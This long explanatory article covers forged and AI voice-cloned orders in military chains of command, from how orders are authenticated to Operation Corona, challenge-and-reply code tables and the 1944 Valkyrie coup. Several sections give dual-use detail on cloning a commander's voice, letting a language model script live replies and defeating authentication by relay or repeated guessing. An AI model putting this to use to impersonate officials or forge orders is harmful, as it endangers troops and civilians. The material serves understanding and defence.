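# Forged and voice-cloned orders in military and government chains of command

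## How orders are checked and what AI impersonation changes

Soldiers and officials receive orders over a command channel, which can be a radio net, a secure message system, a telephone or an ordinary messaging app. Suppose the telephone rings in a battalion's headquarters late one evening. The screen shows the brigade's number, and the caller sounds to the duty officer like his brigade commander. In ten seconds, the caller tells him to keep the battalion in barracks that night, whatever he hears from the city, until the caller rings again. This is a stand-down order, which tells troops to stop, hold fire, stay in barracks or not respond. If the caller is an impostor and the officer obeys, several hundred soldiers will be kept out of whatever happens that night.

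An impostor may want a unit to change sides, not just stand down. A forged defection order presents the change as a command from the unit's own superiors. People were forging orders decades before computers could imitate anyone, but producing a convincing voice now takes less effort. Software can make a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, from a few seconds of recording. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an AI-forged order that made a military unit stand down. Whether one could succeed depends a good deal on how the duty officer checks a telephoned order before passing it to the battalion.

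### From the commander to the barracks

A staff drafts a formal order and a commander approves it. Marine Corps University's *7-41 Signature*, a training module on writing orders, has the commander review and sign the basic order as the final step, and warns against signing before the staff has fixed the gaps. Many orders never go through that process. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches its officers that an order can be anything from a few instructions shouted in battle to a written document as thick as a telephone book. A stand-down order needs no map or annexes, so it is well suited to a telephone call. The rules for routine administration can be stricter. Under HQ RIO's *Verbal Orders of the Commander (VOCO)*, the US Air Force Reserve treats a spoken order for a reservist's travel as a last resort, for when time or a system fault prevents a written one.

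From the commander the order passes to a signaller or a telephone, then to the duty officer, who repeats it to his company commanders. Each person along the way faces four separate questions:

1. Is the sender who he claims to be?
2. Has anyone altered the message?
3. Does the sender have the right to give this order?
4. Is the order lawful?

Authentication checks who sent a message and whether it has been altered. An older U.S. Army regulation prescribes it as the defence against imitative deception, which means entering an opponent's communications while posing as one of its own stations. The regulation covers stations, transmissions and communicators. One of these can be genuine while another is not, as when an enemy speaks over a captured radio. Further down the chain, if a duty officer believes a false order and passes it on, his company commanders hear their real superior on a real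 line, and every check they make on him will succeed even though the order is false.

Confirming the sender's identity does not establish authority, which is the sender's right to give the order. A general whom the government dismissed an hour ago will still pass any identity check, and his codes may keep working until somebody changes them. The highest US military appeals court, C.A.A.F. (2010), put authority first among the attributes of a lawful order. The order must come from a person whom the law authorises to give it, contain a specific instruction and relate to a military duty.

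Recipients get little help from the rules in judging whether an order is lawful. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a collection for lawyers who advise US service members, reprints the relevant ones. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates disobey it at their own peril. The only exception is a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual likewise lets subordinates presume that orders are lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. The legal scholar Ghiotto (2025) argues that service members lack the tools to judge even an extreme case, in which a president orders a commando unit to kill his political rival. A stand-down order is harder to judge, because staying in barracks looks innocent and the harm lies in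 what is happening elsewhere.

The same rules push the duty officer towards obeying the call. An order can take any form and arrive by any method, so long as he can understand it. He must comply at once unless the order allows for delay, and wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer carries up to five years' confinement in peacetime and possibly death in wartime. However, the offence requires that he actually knew the order came from his superior, so he has a defence if he delays to check because he honestly doubts who is calling. That defence could fail, since circumstantial evidence can prove knowledge and a prosecutor could cite the familiar voice.

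Delay causes another problem, specific to stand-down orders. An accountant can safely hold a payment while she checks the call demanding it. But an officer who keeps a battalion in barracks while he checks a call telling it to stay put has already given an impostor part of what he wanted, so a check that takes three hours may be no better than none.

### What each kind of proof is worth

The officer can draw on several kinds of proof:

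- A recognised voice proves that the speech resembles the commander's.
- The number or account on the screen proves which label the network or app attached to the call or message.
- Shared knowledge, such as a remark from this morning's meeting, proves that the caller has come by that knowledge somehow.
- A code from a current code table proves that the caller has access to the table.
- A digital signature made with a cryptographic key proves that someone in control of the key signed exactly this text.
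- A callback, in which the recipient contacts the supposed sender over a separate route that he already knows to be genuine, proves that whoever answers there stands by the order.
- A second person's agreement proves that the order has convinced two people; the two-person rule for nuclear weapons goes further and requires two authorised people to act.

None of these checks shows whether the order is lawful, and most don't show whether the commander has the authority to give it. Calling back to the commander's superior could help confirm that authority, but few officers would do so lightly.

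People usually trust caller ID more than they should. The caller's equipment supplies the number that the recipient sees, and telephone networks long passed it along without checking it. In caller-ID spoofing, the caller supplies someone else's number. Carriers in some countries now sign the numbers of outgoing calls so that the receiving carrier can verify them, but this protection can lapse when a call crosses a network that does not take part. Spoofing changes only the displayed number, so an officer who hangs up and dials the brigade himself will normally reach it. On a messaging app, an impostor may not need to spoof anything, because users commonly choose their own display names and photographs.

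The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, set out how people prove who they are to federal online services. They allow a system to check a face or fingerprint in combination with a physical device, but not to compare voices. NIST objects to relying on bodily traits in general because they are not secret, and others can often collect them online without consent. It also objects that the usual error rate for such systems measures the share of impostors who match by chance and does not account for those who actively imitate someone. The guidelines do not govern battalion telephones, and an officer who has worked under a commander for two years can recognize a pet phrase or a habit of interrupting that a matching program would miss. But the objection about secrecy still applies, because a voice that anyone can record cannot work as a password.

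Codes and keys both depend on secrets, but they differ in what an eavesdropper can do with them. NIST considers passwords vulnerable to replay because the same password works every time. In military challenge and reply, one side sends a fresh prompt that only a holder of the current code table can answer, so an overheard reply is useless the next day. Relay is harder to stop, because an impostor between two honest parties can pass the question to one and the answer to the other. NIST therefore does not count one-time codes entered by hand as resistant to this kind of fraud. A cryptographic login can prevent it by tying the proof to one particular connection, as the common access cards carried by US service members do. Even then, the login does not prove who used the key. Malicious software on a computer might use it without its owner's knowledge, so NIST describes devices that require a deliberate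 act, such as pressing a button.

Calling the sender back to check an order requires no special equipment. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) recommends this against cloned voices because an attacker would have to control two independent channels at once. That holds only if the recipient chooses the second channel. If an impostor says he has a new phone and gives the number, the recipient who calls it will reach the impostor again.

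### How software copies a voice

King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, thinks the term "voice cloning" probably comes from researchers who built synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease. Cloning starts with a recording of the target, which is rarely hard to find for a general or a minister. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) catalogues voice-cloning risks using 569 documented incidents, 1,067 first-hand reports and other material. It notes that politicians and other public figures often have plenty of accessible recordings online. A brigade commander may have far fewer. This gives the duty officer some protection, because the voice he knows best may be one with few public recordings.

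Software then turns the recording into a speaker representation. In one design, a network called a speaker encoder compresses the recording into a list of numbers that represents how the person sounds. The speech model can produce a similar voice from this list because it has already learned from many other people. King points out that the list alone does not hold enough information to rebuild a voice. In another design, the model receives the sample itself, in coded form, and continues it in the same voice, much as a text model continues a paragraph. VALL-E, the best-known system of this type, learned from 50,000 hours of speech and needs a three-second sample.

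The model can then produce speech in two ways. With text-to-speech, a person or a program supplies written words and the model speaks them in the target's voice. With voice conversion, an impostor talks and the model changes his voice to the target's. Xu (2026) explains in *Silence-the-Mimic* that one speaker provides what to say and the other how to say it. In both cases, a final component turns the result into sound.

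Three seconds of sample audio is a minimum, and longer samples help only up to a point. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish text-to-speech system from November, accepts samples of 3 to 30 seconds and works best with 20 to 30. Its similarity score rose from 0.56 with a five-second sample to between 0.64 and 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, but with a full minute the speech broke down into errors. The model also skipped 29 to 49 per cent of the words when the sample's background noise was only 12 decibels below the speech. Its first sound came after about a tenth of a second (83 to 114 milliseconds).

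Live conversion is about as quick. King cites claimed delays of 50 and 71 milliseconds for two systems and considers 50 low enough for conversation. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports an end-to-end delay of 77.1 milliseconds. *MeanVC* (2025) takes about 212 milliseconds, most of it spent waiting for the next slice of speech, but runs on a single processor core. *TVTSyn* (2026) has a delay of about 79 milliseconds on a graphics chip and 132 on an ordinary processor, but the ordinary processor takes 1.2 seconds to compute each second of speech, so the output would fall steadily behind in a long call. The 20 milliseconds reported in *Zero-VC* (2026) exclude computing time. Even so, an impostor with decent hardware can hold a conversation in another person's voice without a suspicious pause.

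Cloned voices have limits that matter to a listener who knows the target. According to King, current speaker encoders capture the physical character of a voice but miss social traits such as accent, mainly because the samples are so short; VALL-E could not reproduce Scottish accents. A live converter also keeps the impostor's timing and changes his intonation little beyond shifting it up or down, so he has to imitate the commander's manner himself. How often listeners notice these flaws has to be measured in experiments.

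### What AI adds to human mimicry

A human mimic can telephone only one officer at a time, and only in the languages he speaks. Software loosens both limits. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-cloning model that anyone can download and run in real time on a laptop or smartphone. If a language model writes the replies, each extra call requires some computing time and a telephone line rather than another mimic. A forger could then ring every battalion in a brigade within a few minutes. This undermines the seemingly sensible check of asking a neighbouring unit. The duty officer rings the next battalion, learns that it has had the same order from the same voice, and mistakes a second copy of the forgery for confirmation.

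Clark and colleagues tested their model on 55 sets of recordings in various languages. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reproduces a voice in another language without a transcript of the sample. A foreign service that once had to find a native speaker with the right sort of voice can now look for the language skills and the voice separately, or have a language model write the words. Accent remains a weak point, for the reason King gives.

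A recorded order fails as soon as the officer asks why or for how long, but cloned speech can now be generated during the call. Text-to-speech starts within about a tenth of a second, so the pause before an answer depends mostly on how fast a language model can compose one. The model can keep answering for as long as the officer keeps asking. It can also draw on personal data, such as a staff list, leaked messages, or the name of the officer's daughter from a social media page. A human impostor could study such things beforehand, but not for forty officers in one evening. Shared knowledge loses much of its value as proof when the caller can look things up during the call.

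A cloned voice does not give the forger a current code table, a signing key or control of the telephone on the brigade commander's desk. He would have to get those separately, and a better voice helps only if it persuades somebody to hand them over. Cloning therefore changes little for a unit that insists on such proofs, but in a unit that relies on familiar voices, it undermines genuine orders as well as helping false ones pass. If the real commander finds out and rings to cancel the false order, the duty officer has two calls in the same voice with opposite instructions, and he cannot tell from the sound which one to obey.

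## False orders by radio and the code tables meant to stop them

For most of the history of military radio, anyone who wanted to give an enemy false orders needed a person who could sound right. In Operation Corona, which ran from October 1943 until the war in Europe ended, the RAF had German speakers in England pose as Luftwaffe controllers and order night fighters to land or fly the wrong way. The Germans tried to counter this by changing who spoke and how. Armies have since relied more on code tables and encryption, which do not depend on how a speaker sounds but have weaknesses of their own.

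### Operation Corona

By the autumn of 1943, German night fighters relied on very few people to direct them by radio. Earlier in the war, each ground controller had used radar to steer a single fighter towards a single bomber. In July 1943 the RAF dropped millions of foil strips over Hamburg, which filled the German radar screens with false echoes. O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, describes the replacement system, in which whole groups of fighters followed a running commentary on where the bombers were heading. Anyone who could pass for the commentator could mislead all of them at once.

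The commentary could badly mislead pilots even without an impostor. On the night of 17 August 1943, eight British Mosquitoes dropped flares over Berlin while nearly 600 bombers flew to the rocket station at Peenemünde. In an interview, IBCC Digital Archive's *Discussion with Peter Spoden 2 January 2011* (2011), the night-fighter pilot Peter Spoden recalled that some 250 fighters circled over Berlin because the controller kept telling them to wait there. Spoden saw fires on the ground far to the north, ignored the order and shot down a bomber over Peenemünde. The order was genuine and would have passed any check on its sender.

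At first the RAF tried to drown the controllers out. In one method, a bomber's radio operator found a German frequency and transmitted the noise of his own engines on it. But a crew that hears noise knows something is wrong and can switch frequencies (Spoden's crew had five or six), whereas a pilot who believes a false order has no reason to switch.

To give believable orders, the British had to know how real ones sounded. The RAF's listening service had its headquarters at West Kingsdown in Kent, where German speakers had followed Luftwaffe radio for years. In *RAF Bomber Command, “Y” Service (B.26 Group)*, West recalls her work there as an operator. Each German patrol had its own call signs, code words and small habits. All the patrols changed frequency every fifth day, so the listeners had to find and identify them again.

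Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* describes a typical night of the operation. Powerful transmitters at Rugby and Leafield stood by during each raid. When operators at Kingsdown heard a German controller come on the air, they passed his frequency to Rugby, where engineers had less than two minutes to tune a transmitter to it. The engineers sent out just enough power for a checking station to confirm the setting. Once the speakers at Kingsdown were ready, the engineers switched to high power, and the speakers' words went by landline to the transmitter and from there to the German pilots.

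The speakers gave false fog warnings so that aircraft would land, and contradicted the real controllers' orders. According to West, they also read out false tuning counts, which kept crews from setting their radios properly, and sometimes broadcast poetry or Hitler's speeches. *Operation Corona*, a short account on Southern Methodist University's website, also describes orders to fly to another patrol area or follow a course that led nowhere.

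Corona first went on the air on the night of 22 October 1943, during a raid on Kassel. The German controller soon noticed a second voice and warned his crews about it. The British speaker told them to ignore the Englishman who was trying to confuse them. When the controller lost his temper and swore, the speaker remarked that the Englishman was now swearing. The controller shouted back that he was the one swearing, not the Englishman. Each speaker was calling the other an impostor, so the real controller's warning did not help the pilots tell which one to obey.

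### How the Germans responded, and what Corona achieved

The Luftwaffe then tried using women's voices. West says that after a Lancaster with a German-speaking operator aboard came down over Berlin, the Germans assumed that the false voices came from such aircraft. They reasoned, correctly, that the RAF would not send women to fly over Germany, so a woman's voice should be safe. But the Corona speakers were in Kent, and the British had foreseen the change and had German-speaking women ready.

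Spoden remembered his commander telling the crews at a briefing one evening to stop listening to any male voice and obey only the German women. Then a woman came on the air, speaking without an accent, and she turned out to be working for the British. Decades later, Spoden still wondered whether she had been flying in one of the bombers.

Sending orders by music worked little better. A German forces' radio station played tunes as a crude code. O'Dell writes that waltzes sent the fighters to Munich and jazz sent them to Berlin. Spoden, who remembered carnival music for Cologne, said the code was not much help. The British drowned out the station with a jammer called Dartboard. FCDO Services' *Aspidistra* describes Dartboard differently, saying that German speakers impersonated ground control over Aspidistra, a 600-kilowatt transmitter that could change frequency in a fraction of a second.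 FCDO Services is the government body whose predecessor built the transmitter. Both accounts may be right, since the same transmitter could carry either noise or speech.

All these countermeasures relied on things that anyone listening could copy, rather than on something the real controller knew and the British did not.

The accounts disagree on how good the impressions were. The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946), based on an Air Ministry account released soon after the victory, credits the speaker with perfect imitations of individual German controllers. Spoden, recalling the events 67 years later, said that crews could sometimes hear a British accent, especially in the letter R. His memory may have been imperfect, and the Air Ministry had reason to boast. The accounts may also differ because Corona used several speakers, who were surely not all equally good.

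Sources also disagree about Corona's effect. *The War Illustrated* reports chaos in the German defences before the Kassel raid was over. CASPIR, a Canadian database of wartime aircraft, quotes the *Bomber Command War Diaries*, according to which the German controller correctly identified the target that night and the RAF lost 43 of its 569 bombers, or 7.6 per cent. O'Dell treats anything above 7 per cent as unsustainable. In two raids on Hanover earlier that month, without Corona, the RAF lost 5.4 and 5 per cent of its bombers. Raids differ too much in weather, route and target for this to prove that Corona failed, but losses did not fall on its first night, whatever confusion it caused.

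The RAF used Corona on every raid from 3 November, but average losses over Germany rose from 4.1 per cent in November to 6.3 per cent in January. O'Dell attributes this mainly to new equipment in the German fighters, including a radar that the foil strips did not affect and receivers that homed in on the bombers' own radar. Fighters that could find bombers themselves needed the controller less, so false voice orders achieved less. The RAF was also using several other jammers and decoy raids, and nobody compared otherwise similar nights with and without Corona. According to Rugby Radio Station, the number of lives Corona saved will never be known.

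Spoden's memory is probably the best evidence that any crews obeyed the false orders. He recalled that the genuine controller usually came back on the air in time to tell them to stay up, but that some landed. Men on the ground then told them that a city was under attack and sent them off again. Even a short interruption could matter. When the RAF designed a different jammer, against early-warning radar, it reckoned that delaying the fighters by only 20 minutes would be a very great advantage.

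### Challenge and reply

No German crew in these accounts asks a controller for a code. The U.S. Army has long taught its radio operators to ask for one. In this procedure, called challenge and reply, every station on a radio net holds the same printed table of letters, which changes at set intervals.

Suppose a radio caller claims to be brigade headquarters and orders a battalion to halt. The battalion's operator picks two letters at random, such as C and X, and says "Charlie X-ray". The caller finds C in the left-hand column of his table, goes along that row to X, and reads off the letter paired with it. In *Authentication Table*, a page from an old Army course on radio jamming and deception, the answer is India. If the caller answers wrongly, the operator challenges again with a new pair. Older Army training gave the caller 15 seconds to reply.

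The station that receives the call always makes the first challenge. A caller who wants authentication must invite a challenge by saying that he is prepared to authenticate. Without this rule, an impostor could call stations on the net, challenge them and use their answers elsewhere.

If all 26 letters are equally likely, an impostor who guesses a one-letter reply will be right one time in 26, or 3.8 per cent of the time. The chance of guessing three replies in a row is (1/26)³, or one in 17,576. Three challenges could take up to 45 seconds, which is an acceptable delay for an order that halts a battalion but a long time under fire.

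A second challenge after a wrong answer helps a genuine operator who misread his table, but it also gives an impostor another guess. If the battalion accepts a right answer on the second try, the impostor's chance of passing by guesswork rises to 1 − (25/26)², or 7.5 per cent. A stricter operator would demand two right answers in a row after a mistake.

Guessing also becomes more attractive when calls are easy to make. If a forger calls 40 units and each asks for a single letter, hanging up if he gets it wrong, he has a 79 per cent chance of getting past at least one of them. If each unit asks for three letters, his chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. The units that caught him would presumably warn the rest. Still, a check that is adequate against one human caller can be too weak against software that keeps calling, and units can fix this by asking for more letters.

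Overheard answers are of limited use to an enemy. A table that covers every pair of letters has 676 possible challenges, so an enemy who has recorded 20 different exchanges has about a 3 per cent chance of knowing the answer to the next challenge. If he guesses when he doesn't know, his overall chance of passing is about 7 per cent until the table changes, compared with about 4 per cent from guessing alone.

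Challenge and reply requires two stations that can talk to each other. Sometimes the receiving stations cannot or should not answer, as when the station in charge of a net orders everyone off the air. That is a kind of stand-down order, which an enemy would want to forge. For such cases the Army taught transmission authentication, in which the sender authenticates himself by adding the next unused pair of letters from a numbered column in a separate table. The receivers check the pair against their own copies. Each column is assigned to particular stations so that no pair is used twice before the table changes. A random guess at the next pair has a 1 in 676 chance of being right.

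This would have suited the Luftwaffe's commentary better than challenge and reply, because hundreds of pilots could not each question the controller. The Army's rules require authentication when a station sends a classified message unencrypted and when it transmits without expecting confirmation of receipt.

### How the tables fail

An enemy could capture the current table, perhaps without its users knowing. Changing tables frequently limits the damage to a day or so, but a false order may need to be believed for only an hour. The security of the codes that identify a president ordering a nuclear strike also depends on who physically holds them.

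An impostor without the table might try a relay attack, in which he gets a genuine station to answer the challenge for him. Suppose he calls a battalion, posing as brigade, and its operator challenges him with Charlie X-ray. He then calls a second battalion that uses the same table, hoping to put the same challenge to it. But he is the caller there too, so the second operator challenges him first, and he cannot answer that challenge either.

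He does better if a genuine station calls him, because the station being called is entitled to challenge first. He challenges with Charlie X-ray, hears the reply India and passes it on to the waiting battalion. He must do all this within the 15 seconds, while a genuine station only has to look up a letter. That would be hard for one person with two radios. Software that listened and spoke on both frequencies could meet the limit more easily, but the genuine station would still have to call at the right moment.

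Neither kind of table authenticates the text of the order. A correct reply letter shows only that someone at the other end had the table when he replied. An enemy with a stronger transmitter could wait for brigade to answer correctly and then break in with his own instructions. The pair of letters at the end of a broadcast isn't tied to the text before it either, so an enemy who blocks the original broadcast while recording it can attach the unused pair to a different order. A digital signature would prevent this, but nobody can compute one by hand from a printed card.

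The most common failure is probably that the person receiving an order doesn't challenge the sender. Challenging a familiar voice in the middle of a fight takes time and may sound insolent. Radio discipline slips easily under pressure, as West found while listening to the Germans. The words "Emil Emil" had puzzled the British for months, until an exasperated German controller asked a pilot why he had not picked up the enemy on his Emil Emil from within two kilometres. His question revealed that it was a radar carried by the fighters.

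### Encrypted radios and shared keys

Modern military radios encrypt speech, which would have stopped Corona in its original form. Without the key, a speaker in Kent would have produced only noise in German headsets, or nothing. But on many radio nets every set holds the same key, so a listener who hears a properly decrypted transmission knows only that it came from a radio with that key, not which radio it was or who was speaking. If 30 radios share a net, anyone using one of them can send an order in the commander's name, including an enemy who captures a radio and uses it before anyone changes the key.

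On such a net, listeners identify each other by call sign and voice. An attacker can learn the call signs by listening with a captured radio, and can clone the voice. Dulin's *You it's me, standby for deepfaked traffic, over*, an essay on threats to US forces, describes a scenario in which an attacker records a regiment's executive officer through the microphone of the officer's own smartphone and clones his voice. With the unit's frequency, call signs and key, the attacker can then change the rules of engagement by radio. Dulin admits that the scenario sounds far-fetched, and getting the key would certainly be the hardest part.

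Encryption may make people less careful, because a voice on a secure net seems to have passed a check already. One of Dulin's remedies is to hand out challenges and passwords on paper before a unit deploys. This helps unless the enemy captures the paper and the radio together, which could easily happen if the operator keeps both in the same vehicle. Giving each officer a separate signing key would reliably tell the members of a net apart. Researchers have also proposed sensors that verify that a voice comes from a live speaker.

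### Cloned voices in military training

The US Army worries about enemies imitating its commanders, but it has also been building tools to imitate theirs. In April 2024 a psychological operations instructor at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, demonstrated a voice-cloning program called Ghost Machine. Nextgov's *How Army special operators use deepfakes and drones to train* (2024) reports that it ran on a gaming laptop and, with good hardware, needed 30 seconds to a minute of someone's speech. One contractor had built it in about six weeks from commercially available models. In one of its examples, a fictional Chinese commander told his troops to surrender.

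Ghost Machine removes the need for a fluent speaker, so its operator may not know how an order sounds. The instructor, a native Spanish speaker, thought the program translated well into Spanish but could not vouch for its Chinese. The Corona speakers would have known at once if an order was badly phrased, but a soldier who types English and broadcasts Chinese might send an absurd order without noticing.

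The program also does not provide a way onto the enemy's command channel. The instructors at Fort Liberty planned to play recordings from loudspeakers, some slung under drones. If a drone overhead plays a battalion commander's voice telling the troops to surrender, they have good reason to suspect a trick, however perfect the voice. The recording might still work by persuading tired soldiers that the enemy has captured their commander.

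The Army was still testing Ghost Machine in March 2026, during an exercise with the 82nd Airborne Division at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Soldier Systems' *The Invisible Front*, a reprinted Army article, describes the exercise, and DVIDS's *The Invisible Front* (2026), the military's picture page, gives the date. Soldiers typed a script, and within minutes the program translated it and read it aloud in a native-sounding voice. The messages were meant to be played over loudspeakers to civilians or enemy units. The article doesn't mention false orders in a particular commander's voice.

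The opposing force at the National Training Center in California is a regular regiment, the 11th Armored Cavalry, which plays the enemy in mock battles against visiting brigades. According to Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026), it clones visiting commanders' voices from online videos of speeches and public ceremonies, then uses the clones to give fake orders. A brigade commander may therefore be vulnerable despite being less famous than a general, since a single video of a change-of-command ceremony, filmed for the families, may be enough to clone his voice.

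The regiment's commander, Colonel Kevin Black, said it had successfully tested these methods, including AI-generated written orders. He did not define success, and the article gives no example of a unit that obeyed. The exercises therefore show that a well-equipped opponent can produce the forgeries with ordinary public material, but not how often soldiers fall for them.

Jamming may make such forgeries more dangerous. US units plan four layers of communication, and when the main network fails they fall back on the others. At the training center this often means switching from a digital map to text chat or a crackling radio. The visiting units then react more slowly and lose track of one another, which makes it harder to notice that an order does not fit the situation. An impostor can also blame the poor connection for anything odd about his voice. An opponent could jam the well-protected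 network first, then give false orders on the backup.

Black trains his junior leaders to decide for themselves when to change networks and to keep fighting without waiting for approval. He meant this as a remedy for jamming, but it should also help against forged orders. A company commander who knows what his brigade is trying to achieve is more likely to question a sudden order to stop.

Some military radio deception doesn't involve orders. The Australian Army has tried out TrapRadio, which uses AI to generate decoy radio traffic, during an international exercise in California. iTnews' *Defence trials AI radiocomms deception technology* explains that the traffic imitates important targets so that an enemy who overhears it wastes effort on the decoys. This differs from imitative deception, which requires the enemy to obey a false order.

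### When a false order is lawful

The law of war generally allows an army to give its enemy false orders. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of war, and lists misinformation as an example. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. The United States never ratified the protocol but has long drawn a similar line. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare listed among legitimate ruses the forging of orders in the name of the enemy's commander and the use of the enemy's signals and passwords.

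Corona's fog warnings and contrary orders were therefore ruses. A forged order to hold fire because a friendly patrol is approaching would be one too. But a forger who falsely says that the two sides have signed a ceasefire, and then attacks the soldiers who have put down their weapons, has used their trust in the law to kill them. The 1956 manual called it treacherous even to announce a false armistice to the enemy.

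A forged order to surrender, like the one in the Ghost Machine demonstration, is lawful as long as the army that forged it honours the surrender. Soldiers who surrender are protected from attack, even if a computer gave the order.

All of this applies only between enemies in an armed conflict. An officer who tries to seize power by forging orders to his own country's troops cannot defend the forgery as a ruse of war, and if he fails he can expect to be tried for mutiny or treason.

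## Berlin, 20 July 1944: teleprinter orders and Hitler's voice on the telephone

Nine months after Corona's first night, army officers in Berlin sent out orders they had no authority to give, based on a false report of Hitler's death. No code table could have exposed the orders as false, because they came from officers with real ranks at the proper headquarters and went out on the army's own teleprinters, machines that sent typed messages by wire.

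The officers wanted to overthrow the Nazi regime and end the war. One of them, Colonel Claus Schenk Graf von Stauffenberg, was chief of staff to General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Reserve Army, the training and replacement troops inside Germany. On 20 July 1944 Stauffenberg carried a bomb into a conference at the Wolf's Lair, Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, and left before it exploded. He flew back to Berlin to lead the coup, believing that Hitler was dead, but Hitler had only slight injuries.

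### A real plan with a false premise

The plotters used an existing army emergency plan called Valkyrie. Jander (2019), in *Coup by Teleprinter*, traces it to the winter of 1941–42, when heavy losses led the General Army Office in Berlin to plan for raising reinforcements quickly. General Friedrich Olbricht, who headed that office and opposed the regime, extended the plan to cover unrest at home, such as a revolt by prisoners of war. The army issued a revised version in the summer of 1943, and every Friday after that the commanders of Germany's military districts told Olbricht's staff how many Valkyrie troops they had ready. This gave the plotters an up-to-date count of the forces available for a coup, mostly from officers who knew nothing about the plot.

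The Valkyrie order told units to be ready to deploy within six hours. Further messages, mostly by Stauffenberg and his brother Berthold, would tell them what to occupy and whom to arrest. The first, *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (Stauffenberg, 1944), opened with "The Führer Adolf Hitler is dead!" It accused party leaders who had never served at the front of trying to seize power, so a commander who believed it would have joined the plotters' coup thinking he was suppressing one. It also declared martial law and put the police, the party and the SS's combat troops under the army.

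The plotters needed Hitler dead because German soldiers had sworn an oath to him personally. Hoffmann (1984) argues in *Warum misslang das Attentat vom 20. Juli 1944?* that nobody could have turned the army against the regime while Hitler was alive.

*20. Juli 1944* (Rothfels, 1960) reprints the messages with their times and signatures. The first bore the name of Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben, as commander-in-chief of the armed forces. He was a real field marshal, but the regime had put him in reserve, and only the plotters had appointed him commander-in-chief. An order sent at 18:00 to arrest senior party and SS officials and take over the concentration camps bore Fromm's name as well as Stauffenberg's, although by then Fromm had refused to take part and the plotters had locked him up. Later decrees bore the name of General Erich Hoepner, whom Hitler had dismissed in disgrace.

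Witzleben and Hoepner belonged to the plot, so only the orders in Fromm's name were outright forgeries. Heinemann (2020), in *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs*, notes that Hitler's headquarters long assumed Fromm was behind them.

A district commander had good reason to obey, because he knew the plan and the messages came from the office that ran it, with the usual secrecy markings. If he had rung that office to check, one of the plotters might well have answered and confirmed everything. For a reliable check, he had to ask someone outside the building, as Fromm did. When Stauffenberg came back and told Fromm that Hitler was dead, Fromm had already telephoned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel at the Wolf's Lair and learned that Hitler was alive.

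### Competing orders

The table gives a timeline of the day. Some of the times come from Hagen (1955), in *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli*, a report that a lieutenant in Berlin's guard battalion wrote in 1944. Accounts differ by up to half an hour on some events.

| Time | The plotters | Hitler's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:42 | Stauffenberg's bomb explodes | Hitler survives |
| From 14:00 | Olbricht's chief of staff starts sending Valkyrie alerts | |
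| 16:10 | The guard battalion in Berlin receives the codeword | |
| 16:30 | Stauffenberg reaches his office; the plotters lock up Fromm | |
| 16:45 | First message over Witzleben's name | |
| From 17:00 | Olbricht and Stauffenberg dismiss the broadcasts as propaganda | The radio reports that Hitler has survived |
| 18:00 | Arrest order over Fromm's name | |
| 19:00 | | Hitler speaks to the guard battalion's commander by telephone |
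| 20:20 to 21:02 | Martial-law decrees over Hoepner's name | |
| 21:05 | Stauffenberg is still telling the districts that Hitler is dead | |
| 22:30 | | Loyal staff officers turn on the plotters |
| 23:30 | | The first guard soldiers reach the plotters' headquarters |
| 1:00 | | Hitler speaks on the radio |

The alerts went out late because an earlier one had been a false alarm. On 15 July Stauffenberg had taken a bomb to headquarters, and Olbricht had alerted troops around Berlin in advance. When Stauffenberg failed to set it off, the plotters had to pass the alert off as an exercise, and Fromm reprimanded Olbricht. They did not dare alert troops in advance again on the 20th, so they waited for news from the Wolf's Lair. General Erich Fellgiebel, the army's chief of signals and a member of the plot, let Berlin know that something terrible had happened and that the Führer was alive. Hoffmann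 writes that Olbricht then went to lunch and did almost nothing until Stauffenberg returned.

Fellgiebel was also supposed to cut off Hitler's headquarters. Hoffmann credits him with blocking the lines, while the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Erich Fellgiebel*, a short biography, records only an attempt. Taylor, in a popular account, writes that he did nothing and speculates, without evidence, that he was a Soviet spy. Both Fromm and the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, still got through by telephone.

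The plotters did not control communications in Berlin. The officer running the signals centre in their own building grew suspicious and began holding back their messages. The signals specialists who were supposed to take over the radio never turned up, so the news of Hitler's survival kept going out. Hitler's headquarters also issued a countermand, appointing Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, commander of the Reserve Army and telling everyone to ignore Fromm's orders.

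The districts therefore had to choose between rival sets of orders, as Turkish soldiers would in 2016. Deciphering took time, and in most districts the message that Hitler was dead arrived together with radio news that he had survived. Most commanders waited, which hurt the plotters because they needed troops to move, though it would have helped the sender of a stand-down order. In Paris, where the plotters had prepared well, troops arrested the SS and its security service as planned.

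### The call in Goebbels's office

Major Otto Ernst Remer's guard battalion was the most important unit the plotters hoped to use in Berlin. His orders came from his real superior, General Paul von Hase, the commandant of Berlin. Hase was in the plot and expected Remer to obey for as long as Remer believed the story. At first Remer obeyed, and his companies began to seal off the government quarter.

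Remer's lieutenant, Hans Wilhelm Hagen, an official of the propaganda ministry in civilian life, had doubts. Remer had told him that the armed forces had taken over the government, and Hagen found it suspicious that no leader's name came with the news. He also thought he had seen a retired field marshal driving through Berlin that afternoon in full uniform. In his later report he called this man the "supposed" field marshal, so his correct suspicion of a coup may have rested partly on a mistaken identification.

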